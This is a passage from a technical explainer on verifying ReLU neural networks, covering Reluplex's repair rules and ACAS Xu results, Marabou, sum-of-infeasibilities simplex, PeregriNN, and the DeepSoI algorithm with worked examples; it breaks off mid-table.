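| Update_f | a is non-basic and a ≠ max(0, b) | Sets a to max(0, b) |
| PivotForRelu | b or a is basic | Swaps it with a non-basic variable from its row, so that an update can change it |
| ReluSplit | The bounds on b allow both signs | Creates two cases, one with upper bound 0 on b and one with lower bound 0 |
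| ReluSuccess | Every variable is within its bounds and every ReLU holds | Returns SAT |

For example, if b = −1 and a = 2, Update_b changes b to 2 and Update_f changes a to 0. Either change repairs the ReLU, and the rules do not specify which to prefer. Update_b requires a ≥ 0 because no value of b could produce a negative a.

As printed, the ReluSplit rule changes only a bound on b. This does not make the ReLU linear, since b = 0 and a = 0.5 would still satisfy the bounds in the active case. The solver must also impose a = b in the active case and a = 0 in the inactive case.

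The rules leave the order of work open. Katz and colleagues always corrected out-of-bounds variables before touching any ReLU:

```
repeat:
    if some variable is outside its bounds:
        correct it with a pivot and an update
        (if no pivot can help, this case is UNSAT: go to the next one)
    else if some ReLU has a ≠ max(0, b):
        if its repair count has reached 5: split on it
        else: repair it, and add 1 to its count
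    else:
        return SAT
```

Each Update_b, Update_f or PivotForRelu applied to a ReLU increases its count. Katz and colleagues chose the limit of five because it worked well in their experiments. The limit also serves as a branching heuristic, because the solver splits on whichever ReLU reaches it first.

With a suitable pivoting rule such as Bland's, this procedure always stops, because correcting the bounds takes finitely many steps, each ReLU gets finitely many repairs, and there are finitely many ReLUs to split. Its answers are correct because pivots rewrite the equations without changing their solutions, updates change only the current values, and every true solution remains in at least one half of each split. The worst case still takes exponential time, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

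### An example solved without a split

Katz and colleagues illustrate the rules on the network used above, with hidden neurons b1 = x and b2 = −x and output y = a1 + a2. Their query asks whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. To put the equations in a tableau, they add one extra variable per equation, here e1, e2 and e3, and fix its bounds at 0:

```
e1 = b1 − x
e2 = b2 + x
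e3 = y − a1 − a2
```

An equation of the network holds exactly when its e is 0. Initially, the three e's are basic and every variable is 0. The variables a1 and a2 have a lower bound of 0, and b1 and b2 have no bounds. The tableau contains none of the triangle's other inequalities.

1. The output y is 0, below its lower bound. It is non-basic, so the solver updates it to 0.5. This raises e3 to 0.5.
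2. Now e3 is too large. The solver pivots it with a1, which gives the row a1 = y − a2 − e3, and sets e3 back to 0. This raises a1 to 0.5.
3. Every variable is within its bounds, but the first ReLU has b1 = 0 and a1 = 0.5. Since b1 is non-basic, Update_b sets it to 0.5. Both ReLUs now hold, but e1 has risen to 0.5.
4. The solver pivots e1 with x, which gives x = b1 − e1, and sets e1 back to 0. This raises x to 0.5 and also e2, since e2 depends on x.
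5. The solver pivots e2 with b2 and sets e2 back to 0, which lowers b2 to −0.5.

The table shows all the values after each step.

| After step | x | b1 | a1 | b2 | a2 | y | e1 | e2 | e3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
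| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, every bound and both ReLU constraints hold, so ReluSuccess returns SAT with the input x = 0.5. The solver needed only one repair and never had to fix the phase of either ReLU.

Katz and colleagues mistakenly write that this network's output is always identical to its input. Their equations give y = |x|, as do the weights in the figure, which are 1 and −1 into the hidden neurons and 1 and 1 out of them. At x = −1, for example, the output is 1. For the output to equal the input everywhere, the second hidden neuron would need an outgoing weight of −1. The mistake does not affect the example because |x| = x for inputs between 0 and 1.

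### Bounds from tableau rows

Each row of the tableau expresses a basic variable as a weighted sum of non-basic ones, so the solver can use interval arithmetic to compute bounds on the basic variable from the current bounds on the others. It replaces an existing bound when the new one is tighter. These bounds are valid whatever the variables' current values are. A positive lower bound on either a or b proves that the ReLU is active. Once the bounds settle a ReLU's phase, the solver can drop that ReLU from the list without a split.

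The method gains its strength from the pivots, because every pivot rewrites the rows and so gives interval arithmetic new combinations to work with. Query U, with y ≥ 0.8 and −0.5 ≤ z ≤ 0.5, shows this. The original rows, y = a1 + a2 and z = a1 − a2, do not fix either ReLU. But simplex first has to raise y to 0.8, for which it can pivot y with a1, and then lower z to 0.5, for which it can pivot z with a2. The rows become:

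```
a1 = (y + z)/2   ≥  (0.8 − 0.5)/2  =  0.15
a2 = (y − z)/2   ≥  (0.8 − 0.5)/2  =  0.15
```

Both ReLUs must therefore be active, with b1 and b2 at least 0.15. But b1 = x and b2 = −x, so x must be at least 0.15 and at most −0.15. The lower bound exceeds the upper bound, so the answer is UNSAT without repairs or splits. This derivation uses no triangles, whereas the linear programs in the previous section needed two rounds of tightening with them.

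When the bounds contradict each other after some splits, the solver abandons the current case. If an early split caused the contradiction, the solver may be able to undo several splits at once, which is a form of conflict analysis.

Most simplex solvers tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time. Katz and colleagues found tightening worthwhile because each ReLU it settles may save a split. Their solver tightened the bounds of the entering variable after every pivot and went through the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots. Because of this tightening, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

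They also describe a shortcut for ReLUs that are almost stable. If the lower bound on b is −0.001, for example, the solver can raise it to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any counterexample it then finds is genuine, but an UNSAT answer does not rule out counterexamples where b is below 0.

### The aircraft experiments

The main test was on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The full system has seven inputs, but the developers limited two of them to fixed values, with five for the previous advisory and nine for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. They trained one network for each of the 45 combinations, and each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

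Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on two of the networks, in the test mentioned earlier with eight satisfiable queries and a four-hour limit. Each query was to determine whether one output could reach some constant. The solvers were Gurobi and four satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. SMT solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with procedures for particular kinds of mathematics, such as linear arithmetic.

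| Solver | Queries solved | Times for those solved |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

The difference is large, but the test was narrow. With only satisfiable queries, it favours a method that moves towards a solution and says nothing about proving that none exists. Gurobi also had to work with the loose encoding that uses one very large constant M. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and to their use of exact arithmetic, which is much slower than the floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex. (Floating-point arithmetic introduces rounding errors, which can make an answer wrong.)

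They then checked the ten properties. The times and splits below are totals over the networks in each row, and the depth is the deepest nesting of splits, averaged over those networks.

| Property | What should hold | Result | Time (seconds) | Splits | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1,500 | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 394,517 | 1,522,384 | 47 |
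| φ2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 UNSAT | 463 | 88,388 | 55 |
| φ2 | (other networks) | 35 SAT | 82,419 | 284,515 | 44 |
| φ3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 UNSAT | 28,156 | 52,080 | 22 |
| φ4 | Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 UNSAT | 12,475 | 23,940 | 21 |
| φ5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 UNSAT | 19,355 | 58,914 | 46 |
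| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 UNSAT | 180,288 | 548,496 | 50 |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – | – |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 SAT | 40,102 | 116,697 | 69 |
| φ9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 UNSAT | 99,634 | 227,002 | 48 |
| φ10 | Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 UNSAT | 19,944 | 88,520 | 49 |

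For φ1, the successful runs took more than four and a half days in total, or about 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits per network. φ4 took only about five minutes per network. The 35 failures of φ2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. (The single UNSAT result for φ2 shows about 190 splits per second, more than 40 times the rate in any other row, so one of its figures may be a misprint.)

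Much of the difference in difficulty comes from the input region. φ3 and φ4 cover only a 300-foot range of distances and a narrow range of angles. φ7, which timed out, allows any distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle and every heading. A robustness test on one network shows the effect more directly. Katz and colleagues chose five inputs and asked whether the advisory could change if each input value moved by at most δ. For one of these inputs, the answer was always UNSAT, but the solving time rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to 221 seconds at 0.025 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1.

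The networks in these 2017 results were at least ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle. Katz and colleagues report no runs with the repairs switched off, so the results don't show how much of the success came from repairing ReLUs. Bound tightening alone could account for many of the avoided splits.

### When repairs undo each other

In step 3 of the example, the repair satisfied both ReLUs but broke the equation b1 = x. The solver restored the equation by changing x, which happened to work, but it could equally have changed b1 back.

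Suppose the input range is −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so that the bounds leave both phases of the first ReLU open. The first three steps are the same. Then:

1. After the repair, b1 = a1 = 0.5 and x = 0, so e1 = 0.5 is out of bounds.
2. The solver pivots e1 with b1 instead of x, which gives the row b1 = x + e1. Setting e1 back to 0 returns b1 to 0.
3. The ReLU is broken again, with b1 = 0 and a1 = 0.5, exactly as before the repair.
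4. PivotForRelu makes b1 non-basic, Update_b sets it to 0.5 again, and e1 rises to 0.5 again.

The simplex rules allow this choice of pivot every time. After three updates and two pivots, the repair count is five and the solver splits on the ReLU. In the active half, the added equation a1 = b1 means b1 can no longer return to 0 unless a1 does too, so the solver has to change x.

A better choice of pivot avoids this loop, but on many UNSAT queries no choice would help. Repairs change the current values but not the bounds or the solutions of the linear equations. So if the linear part of an UNSAT query has a solution, repairs can neither satisfy the whole query nor make the failure rule apply. Only tighter bounds or a split can end the search. The repairs are wasted work unless their pivots lead to tighter bounds.

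Reluplex can also struggle on satisfiable queries. Each repair considers one ReLU and ignores its effect on the others, so it can fix a small violation and cause several large ones. Reluplex has no measure of whether the assignment as a whole is getting closer to a solution. Wu and colleagues identify this weakness in the paper that introduced DeepSoI, noting that the repaired solution can violate the linear relaxation and that the solver can then cycle between repairs and linear programming until it branches. DeepSoI instead gives the linear program a cost function based on the ReLU violations, so every candidate it considers satisfies the linear constraints.

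### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, appeared in 2019 as a new implementation of the same procedure. It replaced GLPK, the open-source solver Reluplex had used, with its own simplex engine, and it accepted max functions as well as ReLUs. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the solver has changed since then.

Marabou still has the outer structure of Reluplex. It searches for values that satisfy the linear constraints, delays splitting on the non-linear ones, and tightens bounds as it goes. But DeepSoI has replaced the repair procedure as the default at each node of the search tree. Wu and colleagues state that DeepSoI provably converges to a solution if one exists and that it consistently outperformed the Reluplex procedure in practice. Marabou also now splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on DeepSoI's cost function, instead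 of waiting until a ReLU has been repaired five times.

Bound tightening now uses the network's layers as well as individual equations. By default, Marabou runs DeepPoly on the latest bounds at every new node and passes the results directly to the search.

Splits also take less work. Adding an equation such as a = b during the search forces the solver to recompute the tableau, so Marabou 2.0 adds variables before the search starts instead. For a ReLU, it can define c = a − b with c ≥ 0. The active case is then the bound c ≤ 0 and the inactive case is a ≤ 0, so a split only changes a bound. Wu and colleagues found that this more than halved the simplex engine's running time. The solver also no longer has to save a copy of the tableau at each split.

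Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Each query ran on one processor core with a one-hour limit. Marabou 2.0's median peak memory use was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 for the early version. The two versions differ in many ways, so these figures do not show how much of the gain came from replacing the repairs.

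### A 2026 return to the original procedure

*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the original Reluplex to image classifiers. The network classifies MNIST digits. Its convolutional and pooling layers extract features, and its fully connected layers choose the label. Reluplex runs only on the fully connected layers, where it searches for a way to alter the label by changing each feature by at most δ. If it finds such a counterexample, a separate procedure works backwards through the earlier layers to construct an image, using linear programming for the convolutions. If the linear program has no solution, the method discards the counterexample.

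For one image of a 6, Reluplex found no change of label at δ = 0.2. At δ = 0.3 it found features that the network labels as a 5, and at δ = 0.5 it also found features labeled as an 8. The UNSAT result at 0.2 applies to features, so it does not directly show how far the pixels can move. The images built from counterexamples contain visible noise, and the method does not keep them within a set distance of the original.

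Xu and colleagues mainly use these images for training. The original network misclassified all of the generated test images. After retraining on a mixture of generated and ordinary images, it classified 99.65% of the generated test images correctly, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 94.98% to 94.89%. This is evidence that the counterexamples are useful as training data. The paper adds no new evidence about repairing ReLUs, because it reports no running times or split counts and does not compare Reluplex with any other solver. Xu and colleagues say their method can currently handle only fairly small networks.

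## Measuring how far a relaxed solution is from a real one

Reluplex does not track overall progress, but linear programming has a standard measure for it, the sum of infeasibilities (SoI). The infeasibility of a variable x with lower bound l and upper bound u is the distance from its current value to the bound it violates, or 0 if it violates neither:

```
V(x) = l − x    if x < l
       0        if l ≤ x ≤ u
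       x − u    if x > u
```

The sum of infeasibilities (SoI) adds up how far each variable is outside its bounds. It is 0 exactly when every variable is within its bounds, so a solver can look for a solution by minimising it. DeepSoI uses the same idea but measures violations of ReLU constraints instead of bounds, which makes the minimum much harder to find.

### Local repair and a global sum

Most SMT solvers use a version of simplex that corrects one out-of-bounds variable at a time, regardless of the effect on the others. Suppose s1 = x + y must be at least 1, s2 = 3x must be at most 0, and every variable starts at 0. The only error is that s1 is too small by 1. Raising x to 1 corrects it, but s2 becomes 3, so the total error rises from 1 to 3. Raising y to 1 instead would have satisfied both bounds.

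These repairs can cycle, so solvers such as CVC4, Yices and Z3 switch to Bland's rule after a set number of pivots. Bland's rule can be very slow on problems that need many pivots.

In *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, King, Barrett and Dutertre (2013) changed CVC4 to minimise the SoI instead. Their version computes how each move would change the sum and never makes a move that raises it. It may push a variable out of its bounds if the total violation of the other variables falls by at least as much. While the sum keeps falling, the solver can't return to an earlier state, because every earlier state had a larger sum. Cycling is possible only while the sum stays the same, so the solver needs Bland's rule only then and can go back to faster rules once the sum falls again.

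King and colleagues illustrate a single step with three variables, all of which start at 1:

```
x1 = 2·x2 − x3
3 ≤ x1 ≤ 7      x2 ≤ 3      x3 ≥ 1
```

Here x1 is too small by 2 and the others are within their bounds, so the sum is 2. A tableau row can hold only a linear function, so the solver uses a linear cost that changes at the same rate as the sum near the current point. This cost adds every variable that is too large and subtracts every variable that is too small. In the example it is −x1, which equals −2·x2 + x3. Raising x2 or lowering x3 would reduce it, but x3 is already at its lower bound. The solver therefore considers raising x2 to each point where x1 or x2 reaches a bound:

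| Increase in x2 | x1 | x2 | V(x1) | V(x2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two of these increases bring the sum to 0. The solver takes the smaller one and stops at the solution x1 = 3, x2 = 2, x3 = 1. Local repair would make the same move here, since x2 is the only variable that can help and raising it by 1 violates no constraint.

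If the minimum of the sum is positive, the constraints have no solution. An SMT solver also needs an explanation, a small set of constraints that contradict each other, so that it can avoid the same contradiction elsewhere. Sometimes no single row of the tableau supplies one, and the solver has to add up the rows of several violated variables. The resulting explanation can include unnecessary constraints. King (2014), in *Effective Algorithms for the Satisfiability of Quantifier-Free Formulas*, gives the example of a query with two unrelated contradictions. The combined explanation includes both, though either would be enough. A heuristic that looks for a smaller set of rows usually finds one with only two rows, and the explanation is then minimal.

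King and colleagues tested the two methods on 652 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Minimising the SoI solved 636 and local repair solved 629. The gain came entirely from "latendresse", a set of 18 problems about biochemical reactions, where the SoI version solved all of them and local repair solved 10. On the 634 standard benchmarks, the SoI version was slightly slower and solved one problem fewer.

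The pivot counts help explain this. On the standard benchmarks that both versions solved, about 95% of the calls to simplex needed no pivots at all, and none needed more than 2,238, so a better measure of progress can't save much work there. On the biochemical set, by contrast, each of the eight timeouts came during one very long call, and these calls had made 18,263 pivots on average when time ran out.

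This is fairly narrow evidence for the SoI. King and colleagues explained that the biochemical problems prompted the work, so they are not an independent test. In a second experiment, with more of CVC4's options switched on, local repair also solved all 18 and took 205 seconds in total, compared with 884 for the SoI version. The overall count was then 645 to 643. The sum seems to protect against the occasional very long search while adding some work to every pivot.

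### An error function for ReLUs

A relaxed solution can violate only the ReLUs, so Wu and colleagues define the error of a ReLU and add it up over the network:

```
E   = min(a − b, a)
SoI = sum of E over all ReLUs
```

The term a − b is the error for the active phase of the ReLU, and a is the error for the inactive phase. Since a − b is smaller exactly when b is positive, the minimum is the error for the phase that matches the sign of b. E therefore equals a − max(0, b), the height of the point (b, a) above the true ReLU. Tighter bounds shrink the triangle and so limit how large the SoI can get.

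At the spurious solution of the two-ReLU network, x = 0 and a1 = a2 = 0.5. Both b1 and b2 are 0, so each ReLU has an error of min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, and the SoI is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Wu and colleagues prove that a solution of the Planet relaxation solves the exact query if and only if its SoI is 0. The proof uses the two lower sides of the triangle, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ b:

1. Both a and a − b are at least 0, so E is never negative.
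2. If E = 0, then one of the two terms is 0. If a − b = 0, then a = b, and a ≥ 0 gives b ≥ 0, so the ReLU is correctly active. If a = 0, then a ≥ b gives b ≤ 0, so it is correctly inactive.
3. Conversely, if the ReLU holds, then a equals either b or 0. One term is 0 and the other is at least 0, so E = 0.
4. A sum of numbers that are never negative is 0 only if each of them is 0. So the SoI is 0 exactly when every ReLU holds. The relaxation keeps all the other constraints of the query unchanged, so such a solution is a real counterexample.

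Without the lower sides, the errors of different ReLUs could cancel. A ReLU with b = 1 and a = 0.5 would have E = min(−0.5, 0.5) = −0.5. If another ReLU had an error of 0.5, the sum would be 0 even though both ReLUs were violated, and a solver that minimised the sum could push the total far below 0. The proof doesn't use the top side of the triangle. It works for any relaxation at least as tight as Planet, including those with cutting planes or constraints over several neurons.

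### Why this sum is harder to minimise

The infeasibility of a variable is the largest of l − x, 0 and x − u. These functions are linear, so their maximum is convex, and so is the sum of infeasibilities (SoI) over all variables. In the table for x1, x2 and x3, the sum changes at a rate of −2, then 0, then 1 as x2 rises, and at a rate of 3 beyond the last row. Because the rate never decreases, the sum can't fall again after it has risen. If no small move from a point reduces a convex function, no large move does either. Simplex can therefore minimise the linear-programming SoI, and a positive minimum proves UNSAT.

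Each ReLU error is concave because it is a minimum of linear functions, and the sum of these errors is therefore concave too. A concave function can rise and then fall, so it can have several local minima with different values.

One ReLU is enough to show this. Take a network with b = x, where x lies between −1 and 1, and output y = a − 0.75x, and ask whether y can be 0.3. The relaxed solutions lie on a line segment with a = 0.3 + 0.75x and x from −0.4 to 0.8:

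| x | a | a − b | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The query is SAT, with x = −0.4 as the counterexample. But a solver that starts at x = 0.4 and only makes small moves that reduce the error will go right and stop at x = 0.8. The error there is 0.1, and every nearby relaxed solution has a larger one. To reach the counterexample, the solver would first have to let the error rise to 0.3. A positive local minimum therefore proves nothing about the query. (Tightening the bounds on b to −0.4 and 0.8 would remove every spurious solution in this tiny case. On a larger query some usually remain.)

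A different error function would not avoid the problem, because an exact measure of ReLU violation can't be convex in general. In query S, the spurious solution lies halfway between two true counterexamples. The value of a convex function at a midpoint is never more than the average of its values at the two ends. So a convex function that is 0 at both counterexamples and never negative must also be 0 at the spurious solution, where an exact measure would be positive. Finding the true minimum of the SoI is also hard in general, because a fast method for it would decide every query fast, and deciding queries is NP-complete.

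The usual way to turn a piecewise-linear cost into a linear program fails for the same reason. For a maximum, a solver can add a variable v with v ≥ l − x, v ≥ 0 and v ≥ x − u. Minimising v then makes it equal to the largest of the three lower bounds. For a minimum, v would have to satisfy either v ≥ a − b or v ≥ a, which is the kind of either/or condition the relaxation was meant to remove.

Optimisation researchers had already used this kind of function for complementarity problems, in which certain pairs of non-negative quantities must each contain at least one 0. A ReLU imposes such a condition on a and a − b. In *Solution of General Linear Complementarity Problems via Nondifferentiable Concave Minimization* (1997), Mangasarian turned the general linear version into the minimisation of a concave, piecewise-linear error function. The minimum value is 0 exactly when the problem has a solution,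 and it is always reached at a corner of the region that the linear constraints allow. Mangasarian's algorithm replaces the function with a linear approximation at each step and provably stops after finitely many steps. However, the stopping point is only guaranteed to meet a necessary condition for a minimum, so it may not be the global minimum.

Some recent verifiers pass the complementarity condition to a nonlinear solver instead. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) sets p = a and q = a − b and requires p·q = 0 for every unstable ReLU. It imposes the exact ReLUs as constraints and minimises the margin by which the property holds, whereas DeepSoI constrains the property to be violated and minimises the ReLU error. Every point that satisfies E-Globe's constraints is a real run of the network, so a negative margin gives a counterexample. (For numerical reasons, the solver accepts products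 up to 10⁻⁵.) A positive margin does not prove that the property holds, because the solver searches only locally. E-Globe therefore combines the solver with lower bounds from β-CROWN inside a search that splits on ReLUs. *LEVIS* (2024), which uses the same condition, notes that standard nonlinear solvers may also stop at a point that is not even a local minimum and still has a direction of improvement.

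### Phase patterns

Wu and colleagues choose in advance one of the two error terms, a − b or a, for each ReLU. This set of choices is called a *phase pattern*. The sum of the chosen terms is a linear function, so minimising it over the relaxation is a linear program that simplex can solve.

At any relaxed solution, the SoI equals the pattern that picks the smaller term for every ReLU, and every other pattern is at least as large. The minimum of the SoI is therefore the smallest minimum of any pattern. No pattern is negative within the relaxation, so if a solver finds a pattern whose minimum is 0, the SoI is also 0 at the minimizing point and the query is SAT, regardless of the other patterns. Proving UNSAT this way would require showing that all 2ⁿ patterns for n ReLUs have a positive minimum.

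Each phase pattern corresponds to one activation pattern. Choosing a − b for a ReLU corresponds to the active phase, and choosing a corresponds to the inactive one. A phase pattern has a minimum of 0 exactly when some counterexample has the corresponding activation pattern. But an activation pattern adds constraints, such as a = b, and if no solution meets them, the linear program returns only UNSAT. A phase pattern changes only the cost, so the linear program returns a solution whenever the relaxation has one. The cost of that solution measures how far it is from satisfying all the chosen phases at once. A solver can compare these costs across patterns to decide which to try next.

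The two-ReLU network has four phase patterns. Since b1 = x and b2 = −x, the terms for the first ReLU are a1 − x and a1, and those for the second are a2 + x and a2:

| Term for ReLU 1 | Term for ReLU 2 | Cost function |
|---|---|---|
| a1 − x (active) | a2 + x (active) | a1 + a2 |
| a1 − x (active) | a2 (inactive) | a1 + a2 − x |
| a1 (inactive) | a2 + x (active) | a1 + a2 + x |
| a1 (inactive) | a2 (inactive) | a1 + a2 |

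The x cancels when both terms are active, so two of the patterns have the same cost function. The smallest of the four is always a1 + a2 − |x|, which is the relaxed output y minus the real network's output |x|. The SoI in this network is therefore exactly the error in the output. At the spurious solution x = 0, so all four cost functions equal 1 and their values there don't favor any pattern.

### PeregriNN's approximate measure

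Two years before DeepSoI, Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *PEREGRiNN*, had already given the linear program a cost function based on the ReLUs. Their solver, PeregriNN, defines the slack of a neuron as a − b and minimises a weighted sum, where i runs over the layers, j over the neurons in a layer, and qᵢ is the weight of layer i:

```
minimise  Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ (aᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ)
```

This cost is linear, so a single linear program finds its true minimum. With equal weights, the cost is the one given by the phase pattern that uses a − b for every ReLU.

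However, a − b measures the error only for active ReLUs. When a ReLU is correctly inactive, a = 0 and b is negative, so its slack is |b| even though its error is 0. In the one-ReLU example, the real counterexample at x = −0.4 has a slack of 0.4, while the spurious solution at x = 0.8 has a slack of 0.1. Minimising the slack therefore leads away from the counterexample. The relaxation that Khedr and colleagues write down omits the top side of the triangle, which moves the minimum to x = 1, but this solution is also spurious. A total slack of 0 would prove that the solution is real, but this can happen only if every ReLU has b ≥ 0.

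Khedr and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the total slack a "quasi-measure" of how close the linear program came to a valid run of the network. PeregriNN is still a complete verifier, because it splits on ReLUs when the linear program does not settle the query. The cost function is meant to make those splits more useful. Minimising a sum of non-negative numbers tends to make many of them exactly 0, which leaves fewer neurons for the search to handle. PeregriNN also fixes phases layer by layer from the input onwards, and Khedr and colleagues choose the weights so that the largest total slack falls in the earliest layer with unfixed phases. The neurons with the worst violations then tend to be those the solver can split on next.

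One experiment compared cost functions on 200 robustness queries about MNIST networks, leaving out the larger networks at the larger ε. For time limits above about 1.2 seconds, the weighted sum proved the most properties. Equal weights proved fewer, but still considerably more than a linear program that accepted any solution. Reversing the weights, so that slack collected in the later layers, made the solver slower. With the normal weights, it proved nearly 130 of the properties with fewer than 25 calls to the linear-program solver. So even an inexact measure can guide the search if it suits the order in which the solver splits.

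DeepSoI uses an exact measure, but can't minimize it with a single linear program. DeepSoI takes its first phase pattern from a solution of the relaxation, and Wu and colleagues suggest that PeregriNN's cost could help choose that solution, though they have not tried it.

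## Driving the violation to zero: the DeepSoI procedure

DeepSoI tries to minimise the sum of infeasibilities one phase pattern at a time, moving between patterns at random. It replaces the call to SOLVE_RELAXATION in the complete search loop, so it runs at every node of the search tree. It returns UNSAT, SAT with a real counterexample, or UNKNOWN. After UNKNOWN, the solver splits a ReLU, as it would after any spurious solution.

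### The procedure line by line

With a and b as before, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues give is:

```
function DEEPSOI(query):
 1   result, v ← SOLVE_RELAXATION(query)
 2   if result = UNSAT: return UNSAT
 3   if a = max(0, b) holds in v for every ReLU: return SAT
 4   f ← for each ReLU: the term a − b if b ≥ 0 in v, otherwise the term a
 5   v, c ← MINIMISE(f)                   # c: the smallest value of f
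 6   k ← 0                                # number of rejections so far
 7   while c > 0 and some pattern is untried and k < T:
 8       f′ ← f with the term of one random ReLU flipped
 9       v′, c′ ← MINIMISE(f′)
10       with probability min(1, exp(−β(c′ − c))):  f, v, c ← f′, v′, c′
11       otherwise:  k ← k + 1
12   if c = 0: return SAT
13   if every pattern has been tried: return UNSAT
14   return UNKNOWN
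```

Lines 1 to 3 are the same as in the search loop. Line 4 turns the spurious solution v into a phase pattern by choosing, for each ReLU, the term that matches the sign of b. This is the smaller of the two terms, so the cost of the first pattern at v equals the SoI at v. ReLUs whose phases are already fixed have no error and need no term. The linear program in line 5 then minimizes the cost for that pattern.

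The loop tries to lower the cost by changing one term at a time. By the theorem in the previous section, a cost of 0 means that every ReLU holds, so line 12 can return SAT. Line 13 is also safe because the loop always accepts a pattern that lowers the cost. If c is still positive when no pattern is left, then no pattern has a minimum of 0. But n open ReLUs have 2ⁿ patterns, so in practice line 13 matters only for tiny queries or deep in the search tree.

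The counter k never resets, and only rejections raise it. T therefore limits the number of rejections in a call, however many accepted moves come between them. With T = 2, a call that ends in UNKNOWN has solved at least four linear programs: the relaxation, the first pattern and two rejected patterns.

Flipping a term can free the search from a point where small moves get stuck. In the one-ReLU query of the previous section, small improvements from x = 0.4 got stuck at x = 0.8. If DeepSoI starts at x = 0.4, where b is positive, it chooses the term a − b, and the linear program also moves to x = 0.8. The only possible flip then replaces a − b with a. The minimum of a is 0, at the counterexample, so DeepSoI moves there without visiting the points in between.

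### Why only the objective changes

Changing the phase pattern does not change the constraints, so a solution found for one pattern is a valid starting point for the next. Simplex can then skip its phase one and start reducing the new cost.

Flipping a ReLU also changes only one term of the objective. Switching that term from a − b to a adds b to the objective, and switching it back subtracts b.

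The current solution can show that a flip is certain to help. Suppose a ReLU has the term a − b, and b = −0.2 in the current solution. Flipping it lowers the cost at that point by 0.2, and solving the linear program again can only lower it further. DeepSoI does not check for such flips and picks a ReLU uniformly at random. Checking would miss some good flips, because a flip that raises the cost at the current point may still lead to a lower minimum elsewhere. Wu and colleagues call both the starting pattern and the way of proposing flips crucial to performance, and leave better versions of each to future work.

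### The acceptance rule

DeepSoI accepts every flip that lowers the minimised cost or leaves it the same. If a flip raises the cost from c to c′, DeepSoI accepts it with probability exp(−β(c′ − c)), where β is a parameter. At β = 10, the value Wu and colleagues use, it accepts an increase of 0.01 about 90% of the time, 0.1 about 37% of the time and 0.65 about 0.15% of the time. It would accept every flip regardless of cost if β were 0, and would reject nearly every increase if β were very large.

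The rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC methods take a random walk whose next step depends only on the current position, and they arrange the steps so that the walk visits some positions more often than others. Here each phase pattern f gets a weight:

```
p(f)  ∝  exp(−β · minimum of f over the relaxation)
```

The acceptance probability is the ratio of the new weight to the old one, capped at 1. This simple form requires that proposing f′ from f be as likely as proposing f from f′, which is true because both are the chance of picking one particular ReLU out of n. Over a very long walk, the share of time spent at each pattern approaches its share of the total weight, so patterns with low violation dominate.

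A fixed β can make DeepSoI almost greedy on one network but often accept uphill steps on another, because costs depend on how a network scales its neurons. In the two-ReLU network, dividing both hidden neurons' incoming weights by 10 and multiplying their outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes every a, every b and every cost a tenth as large. An uphill step that used to add 0.65 to the cost now adds 0.065, and at β = 10 its chance of acceptance rises from 0.15% to 52%.

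### Queries S and U

Write A for the term a − b and I for the term a, so that AI means a1 − b1 for the first ReLU and a2 for the second. With the bounds on x left at −1 and 1, the minimised costs are:

| Pattern | Cost function | Minimum for S | Minimum for U |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | a1 + a2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| II | a1 + a2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AI | a1 + a2 − x | 0 | 0.15 |
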